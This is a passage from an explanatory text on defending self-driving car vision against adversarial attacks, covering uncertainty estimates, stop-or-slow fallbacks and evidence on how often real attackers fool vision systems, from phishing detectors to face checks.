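The calculation is less reliable under attack because its 0.5 percent error rate comes from drives without an attacker. If someone has hidden the sign so well that the camera always misses it, the camera's answer gives almost no information, and the chance that the sign is there stays at about 95 percent. The planner makes the right decision in both cases, but only because one mistake is so much worse than the other. If the two mistakes were closer in severity, an error rate measured on ordinary drives could lead it to drive on. Passing on uncertainty takes little computation, but someone has to measure the error rates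 and keep measuring them as the software changes. The closed-loop driving tests described earlier don't show how much passing on uncertainty helps against attacks.

A fallback is what the system does when its modules disagree. In the design above, the car stops if either the tracker or the map shows a stop sign, so an attacker who wants it to run one must fool both. The car also stops needlessly at the 5 percent of signs on the map that no longer exist. The whole function therefore also needs a limit on needless stops, because otherwise a car that never moved would meet every requirement in the table.

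Slowing down is a milder fallback. At 15 miles per hour, the car can brake in less than 4 meters instead of 15. If it has slowed to that speed by the time it is 15 meters from the line, the camera gets about 50 more frames to find the sign. But some of the patterns that Wang and colleagues tested worked best at close range, so the extra frames may not help. A full stop is probably better on a quiet street, but a sudden stop on a highway can cause a crash, so there the car should slow down gently and alert the driver if there is one.

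There is little direct evidence on how well fallbacks work, since nobody has measured the separate effect of the nearest example, Interfuser's safety controller.

### How often real attackers do this

All this work is hard to justify if hardly anyone attacks vision systems this way. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers had focused on tiny pixel changes without showing that real attackers need them. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, and even a robust detector can't find a sign that isn't visible. Signs also fall over in storms, so on this view designers should deal with ordinary failures first.

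Vassilev and colleagues summarize a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, in which Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that identifies phishing websites from images of web pages. Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have used an optimization method.

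Two accidents with no attacker also support the objection. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, and a self-driving Uber car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

However, a vision system that controls access to money will face people who look for its weak points. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at fraudulent unemployment claims. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said that a man from New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and most of the methods have little in common with the attacks in research papers.

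Making a stranger's car run a stop sign earns an attacker no money, which may be the main reason there are no well-documented cases. The objection is therefore strong for cars and for invisible pixel changes, but weak for face recognition and for web agents that can spend their users' money. For the latter two, designers should test simple tricks before optimized ones.

Some design rules for cars also help against both attacks and ordinary failures, so designers don't always have to choose between them. The rule that a car stops where its map shows a stop sign works just as well if the sign has fallen over. The Tempe crash was partly a failure between modules. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car kept changing its label for the pedestrian and stopped using her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. Requiring the tracker to keep an object's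 history when its label changes would address that failure, and it would also help against an attack that makes labels flicker. Spending on requirements like these is easier to justify than spending on making a detector resist pixel changes of 8 out of 255.

The lack of known attacks on cars is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the cause isn't obvious when a car runs a stop sign. UN Regulation 155 requires vehicles to support the forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. It also requires manufacturers to report new attacks to the authorities at least once a year, but not to publish those reports.
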